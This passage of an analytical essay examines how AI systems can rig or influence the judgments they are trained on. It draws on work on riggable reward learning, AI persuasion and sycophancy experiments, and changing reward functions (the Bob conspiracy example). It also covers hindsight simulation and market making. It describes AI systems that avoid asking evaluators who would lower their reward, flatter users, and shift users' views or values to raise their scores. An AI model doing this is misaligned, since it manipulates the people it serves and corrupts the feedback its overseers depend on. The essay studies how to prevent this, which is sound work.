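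The researchers trained a standard AI, which takes its reward function from the first parent it asks, and a "counterfactual" AI, for which the right function is whatever the mother would say if asked. They took the mother's answer as correct when they scored both. Each learned by trial and error, in 1,000 separate training runs for each set of beliefs. The best policies had these values:

| What the AI believes | Standard AI, by its own function | Standard AI, true value | Counterfactual AI |
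|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is independent and equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard AI can predict the mother's answer perfectly, but the answer counts only once the AI has asked her. It uses five steps to walk to her and back before taking the money. The counterfactual AI takes the money at once.

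In the second row, the standard AI can predict that either parent would say "doctor", which would limit its reward to at most 1. It therefore asks nobody, keeps the mixed reward function and takes the money. Under that function it scores 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. Under the correct function the money is worth nothing, so it scores −0.1. An assistant trained on collected ratings could do something similar by never asking users who seem to regret its advice for a rating.

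In the third row, the standard AI has no reason to expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, so it asks the father, who is closer. It averages 5.2 by its own function. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. This loss depends on treating the mother as right, since the AI would lose nothing by asking the father if his opinion were just as good.

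### Learning what would have been said

The counterfactual AI illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the AI must follow the function that someone put there an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If it must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must follow the function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on, it has nothing to gain by writing one, because what it writes is no evidence of what people would have written without it.

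To apply this remedy to any learning process, a developer chooses a default policy, such as staying switched off or always asking the mother. For each world w, he works out which histories would follow if the AI kept to the default, and what the original process would conclude from each:

q(R | w) = Σ P(h | default policy, w) · p(R | h)

The sum runs over all complete histories h. The AI can behave as it likes, but its reward function depends only on w.

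The remedy provides a fixed target, but the developer chooses that target by choosing the default policy. In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the father's opinion never counted. If the researchers had made the AI walk west by default, the father would have been right in every world where the parents disagreed.

For the woman on the coast, the target might be the score she would give in year 5 if the assistant had said nothing more after its first advice. This removes the assistant's later influence, but her neighbors and her first winter would still affect the score. It also removes any good the assistant did later. For example, if she would have heard about the flood warnings only from the assistant, the target would be the score she would give without knowing about them.

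The definition also has to be precise. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that an AI can connect to the world. People would also have to settle much of this in advance, because a process they can revise while the AI is running is almost certainly riggable. This is a substantial drawback, since developers usually want to be able to correct their mistakes. The paper leaves open whether some compromise could be nearly unriggable and easier to specify and revise.

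Its appendix offers another method, which cancels the AI's influence by arithmetic. Suppose one action guarantees that the AI will be given the banker's reward function, and another lets a fair coin choose between the banker's and the doctor's. With the first action as the default, the method adjusts the results of the second so that they also average to the banker's function. If the coin picks "banker", the AI's reward function is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, and if it picks "doctor", the function is an equal mixture of the two. This makes the process unriggable, but again the AI may pursue a goal that no evaluator stated.

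### How far one conversation moves people

These results assume that an AI can change what its evaluators say. How much it can change them has to be measured, and the largest effects come from experiments in which researchers instruct an AI to persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

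Randomly chosen online workers moved people 4.7 points toward the proposal compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters (95 percent interval 3.1 to 6.1). Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

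The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, those that made more factual claims per conversation were also more persuasive.

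Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). A developer therefore has less reason to welcome this influence as a faster way of informing evaluators than if all the claims had been true. An evaluator's sense of having learned a lot is poor evidence that her new score is based on better information.

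Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, when 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up.

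In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect of either.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the first effect would raise a score by about 0.13 and the later one by about 0.02. So if an evaluator talks with an AI once and has no further contact with it, waiting removes most of its influence on her score. We can't tell from the experiments what happens to someone who talks with the same assistant every week for five years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects.

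### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also change people's judgments by telling them they are right, without trying to persuade them of a particular view. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behavior. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did, though newer models may differ.

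In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it in eight exchanges with an AI. For half of them the AI endorsed their actions, and for the other half it questioned them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people whose actions were questioned (95 percent interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (interval 0.22 to 0.75). The first difference equals about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

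They also rated the flattering version's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. A developer who trained on those ratings would reinforce the flattery that changed people's judgments in the system's favor, even if the system had no aim of changing anyone's mind. The child, by contrast, deliberately compares the two parents, but in both cases the target depends on the AI's behavior.

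Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one and had no neutral version. The 1.03-point difference therefore doesn't measure how far the flattering AI moved people from their earlier view, because the critical AI may have moved them the other way. The researchers took the measurements right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

In another of their experiments, some participants believed that a person had written the advice, and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and rated its answer lower, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. Labeling advice as AI-written may therefore lower the approval it gets without protecting the judgment behind that approval.

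### Suggestions that appear while someone writes

An AI can also influence people through the text it suggests, without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

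Two later experiments with 2,582 people found the same kind of shift. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' attitudes moved toward the position of an assistant that suggested completions for their text. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and adds that people's attitudes moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

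Participants generally didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had tried warning people before or after the task, but "nothing helped". A developer therefore can't rely on asking evaluators whether the AI has influenced them.

Warnings may work better when they give people a reason to see the AI as an opponent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had first read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed. But it was arguing for the economists' consensus under instructions to be truthful, so the warning may have helped people keep a mistaken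 belief. If an evaluator resists whatever an AI tells her, the score she gives still depends on the AI's behavior.

Researchers in the writing experiments deliberately instructed their assistants to show a clear bias, and most commercial products have no such instructions. However, *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any writing assistant has to offer some framings, examples and arguments rather than others. Removing an assistant's open opinions reduces its influence on a user's judgment but doesn't eliminate it.

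### Changed beliefs and changed values

Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies, which can change with a person's beliefs or values. The AI systems were instructed to provide information, and they changed attitudes more when they made more factual claims. This suggests that much of the change was in beliefs, but the ratings don't separate changes in beliefs from changes in values.

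This difference matters to a developer deciding whether to wait for a later judgment. If an assistant raises the woman's score by wrongly telling her that the railway will stay open, the score will fall back when the trains stop. If the assistant instead persuades her to give quiet more weight, nothing she later learns about the town will reverse the change. Even an idealized judgment, made with full information, would preserve the change if it started from her new standard.

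The fading of the policy effects is therefore weak evidence about values. People may forget a list of claims within months but keep a new sense of what matters, or a single conversation may never have changed their values.

The experiments on flattery come somewhat closer to isolating a standard. In two of them, participants read one of four written conflicts and imagined being the person at fault. Everyone given the same conflict read the same description, but those who then read a flattering reply rated themselves more in the right, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. The replies may have changed readers' standard of conduct, but they also discussed the conflict and may have changed what readers inferred about it. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so readers may have applied their usual standard to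 a one-sided account.

To check whether the conversation changed participants' standards, researchers could use the test with old cases and have participants judge strangers in similar conflicts before the conversation, right after it and several months later. Participants should become more lenient toward strangers who behaved as they had only if their standards have changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. But a person's stance on one question could change because their beliefs about the facts changed, so the new stance would need the same check with other cases.

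The experiments described here can't show how much an assistant changes someone's values over years of ordinary use. Most of them involve one session with a stranger's AI, and the longest follow-up measured policy attitudes. Sharma and colleagues' research on Claude covers real conversations, but it doesn't follow individual users over time.

### Measuring an assistant's effect on its own scores

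Because rigging is a difference between policies, a developer can look for it by varying the assistant's behavior at random. Suppose many people receive the same advice to move to the coast. The assistant then stops contacting one group and keeps in touch with another. A third group hears nothing more from the assistant but receives a short, neutral list of the facts it would have mentioned. After a year, everyone scores the original advice.

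If the average scores are 0.60 with silence, 0.66 with the list of facts and 0.78 with continued contact, true information accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.18 difference between silence and continued contact. The remaining 0.12 comes from something else the assistant did, such as choosing what to emphasize, making false claims or changing what people care about. Asking people to judge old cases about strangers would help show how much of that 0.12 reflects a changed standard.

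Detecting late effects requires many participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 40 people per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13, the size that Hackenburg and colleagues found right after a conversation. To detect a difference of 0.02, close to what remained months later, the developer needs about 1,600 people per group, and more if some drop out.

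Equal averages don't rule out influence, as the chess example showed. Suppose the railway is equally likely to stay open or close, and the groups give these scores:

| | Railway stays open | Railway closes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant falls silent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Assistant keeps in touch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Here the assistant has made people with a railway resent the noise, and people without one glad of the quiet. These effects cancel out in the averages, so a developer who compared only those would conclude that continued contact had no effect. The developer has to compare the groups separately for each important fact, which requires even more participants.

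Such an experiment covers only the kinds of behavior the developer thought to try, but a process is unriggable only if every available policy gives the same expected result. A newer version of the assistant may also be able to persuade people in ways that the tested version could not, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison whenever he replaced the model.

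## What to train on when judgments move

If an evaluator's judgments depend on when and how she reaches them, a developer has to decide which ones to train on. Every choice gives the AI some reason to change her, to keep her as she is, or to do nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues model an AI that acts in a series of steps. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a state of mind θ. The AI's action a can change both, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward function R_θ scores each step as the person would judge it in state of mind θ. The model does not specify which θ's scores the AI should maximize.

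θ is broader than a standard. It includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects a judgment, because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, present methods of learning rewards from feedback don't separate these from a person's preferences.

Their main example is Bob. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. By his natural standard, each exposure costs 100. By his changed standard, each exposure earns 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 by his natural standard, and the AI adds up the scores that Bob would give at the time of each step. The first exposure costs 100 because he hasn't changed yet, and every later one earns 100, so H exposures in a row are worth

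−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The horizon H is the number of steps the AI takes into account. With a horizon of one step, the AI leaves Bob alone. With two steps, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores the same as leaving him alone. With any longer horizon, the best policy is to turn him into one and keep him that way, even though he would have objected at the start.

A short horizon would protect Bob but cause problems in other cases. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait scores higher than news at first but then leaves the user disillusioned with everything the system recommends. An AI with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon chooses news.

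A developer may also be training a system over a longer horizon than he thinks. Suppose a video service always picks the next video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, this procedure approaches the policy of a system that plans the whole session. An assistant retrained every year on scores that users give a year later could learn to influence users over the long term in the same way.

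### Eight choices of whose judgment counts

The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, applied to every step | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI gains by winning her over, whatever she wanted before |
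| Initial | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Changing her later standard earns nothing directly | It can lock in a mistake and still reward influence |
| Natural evolution | Those she would have had without the AI | She can grow without the AI choosing the direction | It rules out help in improving her standards, and can still reward influence |
| Real-time without influence | The person's at each moment, but her standards must develop as they would without the AI | It forbids influence outright | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
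| One step ahead | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI ignores what it could gain from a changed person | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged | One standard that someone has chosen as correct | It works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the AI may still lead her away from that standard |
| Unanimous improvement | Every standard she could come to hold | No version of her expects to lose | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

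A developer can't pick the right row from the numbers alone, as Bob's case shows. Carroll and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has energy she will want more nudges. Many people would accept the nudge and reject the conspiracy content in Bob's case. Because the two cases share a structure, no formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities can give both answers.

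The real-time objective also relies on comparing scores from different states of mind. Suppose that, by her natural standard, a person scores each step 5 if the AI leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. By her changed standard, the same actions score 25 and 20. Over five steps, leaving her alone earns 25 in total. Influencing her for four steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The AI therefore influences her, even though she prefers to be left alone under both standards, just because she scores everything higher after she changes.

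### Freezing the initial standard

A developer who collects ratings, fits a reward model to them and trains an AI against that model may be using the initial standard without choosing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests this can happen when developers adopt a particular set of values as a permanent target, or when a personalized assistant treats the preferences it currently infers from a user as the ones it should serve.

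This works well for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because five exposures then score −500. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his ratings, every exposure earns 100, so the AI keeps supplying them. If a chance event returned Bob to his natural state, the AI would convert him again. Collecting new ratings may not help, because the AI has kept Bob in a state in which he asks for more exposures.

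An AI with a frozen target can still have a reason to change a person's standard, because the change may produce behavior that the old standard favors. Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. By his original standard, one unit scores −1 and two units would score 0. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his original standard. By his new standard, the same day scores −5, because he is both worried and short of his goal.

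Frozen targets also go out of date. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which people's preferences shifted while the reward model stayed the same. The results included reward hacking, in which an AI raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A developer who collected ratings from the same people over a long period would at least see when the frozen target no longer matched their judgments.

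The initial standard is easier to defend when the developer applies it to facts learned later. In the earlier example of the hundred residents, this meant scoring the advice at 0.70, its value by the year 1 standard given what people knew in year 6. The developer can then use what the residents learned without rewarding the assistant for what they came to want. The developer still has to justify choosing the year 1 standard, which is hardest if the residents held it because of ignorance or pressure.

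### Letting the final standard decide

The final objective applies the standard a person holds at the end to everything that came before. For Bob, this goes wrong after one exposure. By his natural standard he rates that exposure −100, but it changes him, and he then rates it +100. Five exposures are worth 500 by his final standard, compared with 300 under the real-time objective, because the first exposure no longer counts against the AI.

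Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human preferences resembles this objective. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer can affect the judgment that scores it. On this view, a flattering answer is preferred partly because it has changed the reader. The resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions, since the people who rate answers for training often aren't the people who use the product.

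For the woman on the coast, the final objective means training only on her last score. A developer could defend this with good evidence that her standard improved over time and that the assistant did not influence the change. Without that evidence, the objective gives the assistant five years to win her over without penalizing it for her earlier objections.

### The standards a person would have had anyway

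Under the natural-evolution objective, the AI does whatever scores best by the standards the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. At each step, the score is

Σ P(θₜ = θ | AI does nothing) · R_θ

where the sum runs over every θ she might have at that step. This applies the counterfactual remedy for rigging to a person's standards, with inaction as the default.

Suppose that, without further contact with the assistant, the woman on the coast would have a 60 percent chance of giving quiet a weight of 0.7 and a 40 percent chance of keeping it at 0.5. The town rates 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for career prospects, so her score for it would be 0.72 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The target is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.67. If the assistant persuades her to give quiet a weight of 0.9, her score rises to 0.84, but the target stays at 0.67.

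To estimate those probabilities, the developer needs people the assistant left alone, such as the group it stopped all contact with in the earlier experiment. Such people become harder to find as AI use spreads, because their friends, colleagues and newspapers may pass on its influence.

The objective doesn't stop the AI from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek dreams of being a poet, even though the life wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries it and keeps his ambition. The AI's actions are scored by that ambition, so it pushes him into poetry. Derek hates being a poet, but that judgment doesn't count because he would never have reached it without the AI.

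A developer might try to forecast how a whole society's standards will change. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes ProgressGym, a project that makes moral progress part of alignment and examines how records of past moral views could inform later choices. Such a forecast could keep an AI from entrenching the opinions of the year it was trained. But there is only one history to learn from, and it can't show whether people were discovering something or reinforcing views they had started with by chance. The developer would be betting that past changes were improvements and that the next ones will be too.

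### Improvements that every standard supports

Instead of choosing one standard, the developer could require the AI to do no harm by any of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, by every standard the person could come to hold, its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other permitted policy is better by one standard without being worse by another. The method never has to compare scores from different standards, so it avoids the trouble with inflated numbers.

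The paper allows the AI some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is best, but both would consider staying undecided the worst result. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

Suppose the woman still lives in the capital, and doing nothing means that she stays there. The assistant could recommend the coastal town or a suburb that deserves 0.6 for quiet and 0.85 for career prospects. Her scores depend on the weight she gives quiet:

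| Weight on quiet | Stay in the capital | Suburb | Coastal town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

If the standards in the top two rows are the only ones she could come to hold, the assistant can recommend the suburb but not the town. If she could also come to give quiet a weight of only 0.1, a difference of 0.01 under that standard rules out the suburb too. The assistant then can't recommend moving, even if she now gives quiet a weight of 0.8 and would gain a great deal from it.

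In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction, which is what most people would want. The same is true for Diana of what the rule permits, since the nudge is bad by her tired standard. Because the rule excludes any action that is bad by even one standard the AI could produce, a more persuasive AI may have fewer permitted actions. Carroll and colleagues say that when the rule permits only inaction, people should consider whether to build the system at all.

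The rule, like the natural-evolution objective, has to define what counts as doing nothing. This is clear enough when an assistant could decline to make a recommendation, but less clear for a search engine, which has to put some result at the top.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) would ask how an AI may affect the way a person's judgments develop, instead of which judgment it should satisfy. They want her values to stay coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and approved by her on reflection. They also separate short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which could help a developer see that a late-night request for videos and a decade-long wish to read more are different kinds of evidence. But different definitions of reflection can lead to different answers about which values she would approve. The proposal is most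 useful for ruling out methods such as deception, which a developer can identify without knowing where the person's values should end up.

### What a delayed verdict corrects

Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation addresses the narrower problem where the customer's standard stays fixed but her forecast is wrong. They distinguish foresight value, the result she expects after talking to the chatbot, from hindsight value, the result a world model predicts without access to the conversation.

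Suppose a television has a 30 percent chance of meeting a shopper's requirement. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90 percent, her foresight value is 0.8. A simulator that wrongly puts the chance at 40 percent gives a hindsight value of −0.2. This value is also wrong, but the chatbot can't increase the error by making bigger promises.

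To train their chatbots, the researchers had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer and simulate the outcomes. The simulated customer talked with two chatbots, made decisions and chose the service it preferred. This produced 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, recommending restaurants and advising students on courses. In the shopping task, the score for a purchase that met the requirement was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

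When the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell, eventually below zero in the shopping task. When they trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and real value rose.

The experiment with 200 people showed the same difference. Decisions had an average value of −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by asking buyers whether they wanted to keep or return the product, was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second. Immediate ratings correlated with real value for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not detectably for the other.

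The benefit extended beyond shopping to a set of tests for invented facts, where the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43 and the version trained on hindsight scored 0.50. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and a language model gave the training feedback, so the gain may differ for current systems with human evaluators.

Waiting, or simulating the wait, corrects mistakes about what will happen, but several other errors remain:

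- An evaluator sees only the outcome of what she did. In the human experiment, people who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating. A chatbot that had talked someone out of a good purchase would not lose points for it.
- Some consequences arrive after the evaluator gives her verdict. A simulation of one purchase can end when the box is open, but a simulation of a move to the coast would have to cover years of work, friendships and storms. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.
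- The evaluator's standard may change. The simulation has no way to represent a chatbot that makes people care less about resolution.

A developer could extend the simulation to include changes in the customer's standard, but would then have to decide which standard to use for scoring the chatbot. If the simulated customer judges by a standard that the chatbot helped to create, the chatbot can again raise its score by changing her. If she judges by her original standard, the developer has chosen the initial objective, which risks lock-in.

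### When to stop the clock

A developer can also try to predict where an evaluator's opinion would end up after she had heard all the arguments. Evan Hubinger proposed a way to train a model to do this in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, M, predicts what probability the evaluator will give to a claim at the end of the procedure. Another model, the trader, gives her an argument chosen to move her as far as possible from M's prediction. M then predicts again, the trader gives another argument, and so on. Afterward the developer keeps only M.

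Hubinger explains the idea with a betting market. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true costs p, and a share that pays a dollar if it is false costs 1 − p. Someone who can move the probability to q gets back, on average, q/p per dollar spent on the first kind of share, or (1 − q)/(1 − p) per dollar spent on the second. If the price is 0.5 and he can move the probability to 0.8, a dollar spent on the first kind returns $1.60 on average. The price is stable only when no one can make an easy profit by presenting an argument. Hubinger therefore takes a stable price as an estimate of what the human would believe after hearing every possible argument.

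The procedure can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when M's predictions have converged. With a fixed number, M learns to predict whatever the human thinks at that point, which may have little to do with the judgment she would eventually have reached. Suppose her score starts at 0.2 and closes 1 percent of the remaining distance to 0.9 each round. After 20 rounds it is only 0.33, so a developer who stopped then would train on a number that mostly reflects the human's starting score.

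The number of rounds she needs also depends on the question. A commenter on the proposal gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers when each argument can state the sum of only two. In market making, she needs about as many arguments as there are numbers, so a list of 1,000 takes roughly 1,000 arguments. In a debate between two AI systems, the same list takes about 10. She only has to follow one disputed branch of the calculation, so the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

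Stopping at convergence avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the developer has to recognize convergence. In the example above, the first change is 0.007. A rule that stops when the score moves by less than 0.01 would end the procedure at once, with the score at about 0.2.

The harder case is a question that takes longer to settle than any question in training. If every training question settled within 20 rounds, the human's opinion at round 20 was always her final opinion, so M could have learned to predict either one without making errors. On the slow question, M would answer 0.33 if it had learned to predict her opinion at round 20, and 0.9 if it had learned to predict her final opinion. Nothing in the training data favors the latter. A developer could check which one M learned by training it only on faster questions and testing it on the slowest ones he has. He would still have no test for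 questions that take longer than those.

A stable prediction also doesn't imply a stable evaluator. Suppose one argument always moves her to 0.8 and another always moves her back to 0.4. At a price of 4/7, or about 0.57, a dollar returns $1.40 whichever way the trader moves her. M's prediction can therefore settle near 0.57, even though she never holds that opinion and would keep changing her mind as long as the arguments kept coming.

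Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones, so the procedure could converge on an error. He proposes letting the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their reasoning, so it can profit by exposing an earlier lie. He also wants each model to consider only its next step, because a trader that planned ahead could earn more by releasing information in small pieces. If these safeguards failed, the developer would have trained one system to manipulate people and another to predict the effect.

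### Training only where routes agree

When an evaluator's final judgments depend on the route of reflection, a developer can train only on the judgments that most routes share. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly relies on agreement, but among the wishes of all humanity, whereas this method needs only a set of comparisons between answers and several routes of reflection for each comparison.

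Suppose he runs thirty routes. On all thirty, the evaluator prefers advice that mentions the town's floods to advice that omits them. She prefers the town to the capital on sixteen routes and the capital on the other fourteen. He trains on the comparison about floods and leaves out the one about where to live.

A small number of routes can agree by chance. If 20 percent of all possible routes would lead her to the opposite preference, four randomly chosen routes would all agree 41 percent of the time, while thirty would all agree about 0.1 percent of the time. The routes also need to differ in ways that matter. If the same assistant chose the arguments on all of them, their agreement may only show that the assistant is persuasive.

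If the developer leaves a disputed comparison out of training, the model will still recommend something when a user asks where to live, and its answer will depend on what it learned from the other comparisons. So the developer has to train for disputed cases too, for example by rewarding answers that describe both places fairly and explain which of the user's priorities would decide between them. Evaluators are more likely to agree that such an answer is good, even if they would choose different places themselves.

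The main drawback is that the AI gives the least guidance where people disagree, which is often where they want help. Agreement can also come from a shared blind spot. If every route starts from an evaluator who has never considered the interests of the town's seasonal workers, thirty routes may all lead to the same advice, which ignores those interests.

The rule is less strict than unanimous improvement because the developer can accept agreement on 95 percent of routes and exclude routes that involve deception, but he has to defend both the threshold and the exclusion. A lower threshold gives him more to train on but overrules more of the people the evaluator might have become.

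### Keeping decisions reversible

While routes disagree, the AI can favor actions that people can undo. For example, the woman could rent in the town for a year before selling her apartment in the capital.

Suppose she is equally likely to end up scoring life in the town at 0.9 or 0.3, and life in the capital is worth 0.55 to her. A permanent move has an expected score of 0.6. With a trial year, she stays if she likes the town and goes back if she doesn't, so her expected score is (0.9 + 0.55)/2 = 0.725, minus the cost of the trial. If renting and keeping the apartment cost the equivalent of 0.05, the trial is worth 0.675, which beats either permanent choice. She should move permanently right away only if the trial costs more than 0.125.

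This calculation treats her judgment after the trial year as the right one. If people become fond of nearly any place after a year, she will stay in the town whether or not the advice was good. The option to return won't protect her, because she can't easily undo the change in what she wants. Bob's conversion is fully reversible, since he would return to his natural state if the AI did nothing for one step. But an AI with the real-time objective never reverses it, because by then Bob doesn't want to go back.

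A developer can reduce this problem by having people decide in advance what would count as a reason to reverse their judgment. Before she leaves, the woman could write down that she will return if she has made no friends and her income has fallen by a third. She can still overrule the note later, but if she does, she will see that her standard has changed.

Reversibility can also conflict with a deliberate commitment. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant treats every instruction as reversible, it can't help her keep the commitment, but if it treats the first instruction as final, she can't change her mind. If it waited a day or a week before dropping the first instruction, a passing change of mind wouldn't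 undo the commitment, but a lasting one would.

A developer can store each training judgment with its date and the facts the evaluator had, keep earlier versions of the reward model, and retrain when he learns that he chose the wrong standard. But revisions made while the AI is running almost certainly make the process riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues warned. The developer therefore needs to base revisions on evidence from people the AI hasn't been able to reach, which becomes harder to get as more people use the AI.

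Some choices can't be delayed. A job offer on the coast may expire on Friday, and refusing it may be as permanent as accepting it. An AI that always favors delay would then be deciding for her. In such cases the developer has to use one of the standards in the table of objectives, despite its faults.

### Matching the choice to the outcome

What a developer should train on depends on which of the four outcomes the tests indicate. The outcome may differ between questions for the same evaluator, so a developer may need more than one row for that person.

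| What the judgments do | A defensible choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| They settle on the same value by every route | Predict the late judgment, correct for known drift and use hindsight where outcomes are available | Time or simulation error, and any mistake that all routes share |
| They settle on different values | Train on comparisons where nearly all routes agree, and favor reversible actions on the rest | Less training data, and less guidance on the disputed questions |
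| They never settle | Choose a dated standard openly, apply it to the latest facts and review the date regularly | Someone has to defend the date, and the target lags behind or locks in a mistake |
| They settle where the AI pushed them | Use judgments from people the AI has not influenced, or allow only changes that are improvements by every standard | Control groups, the loss of some good influence, and often inaction |
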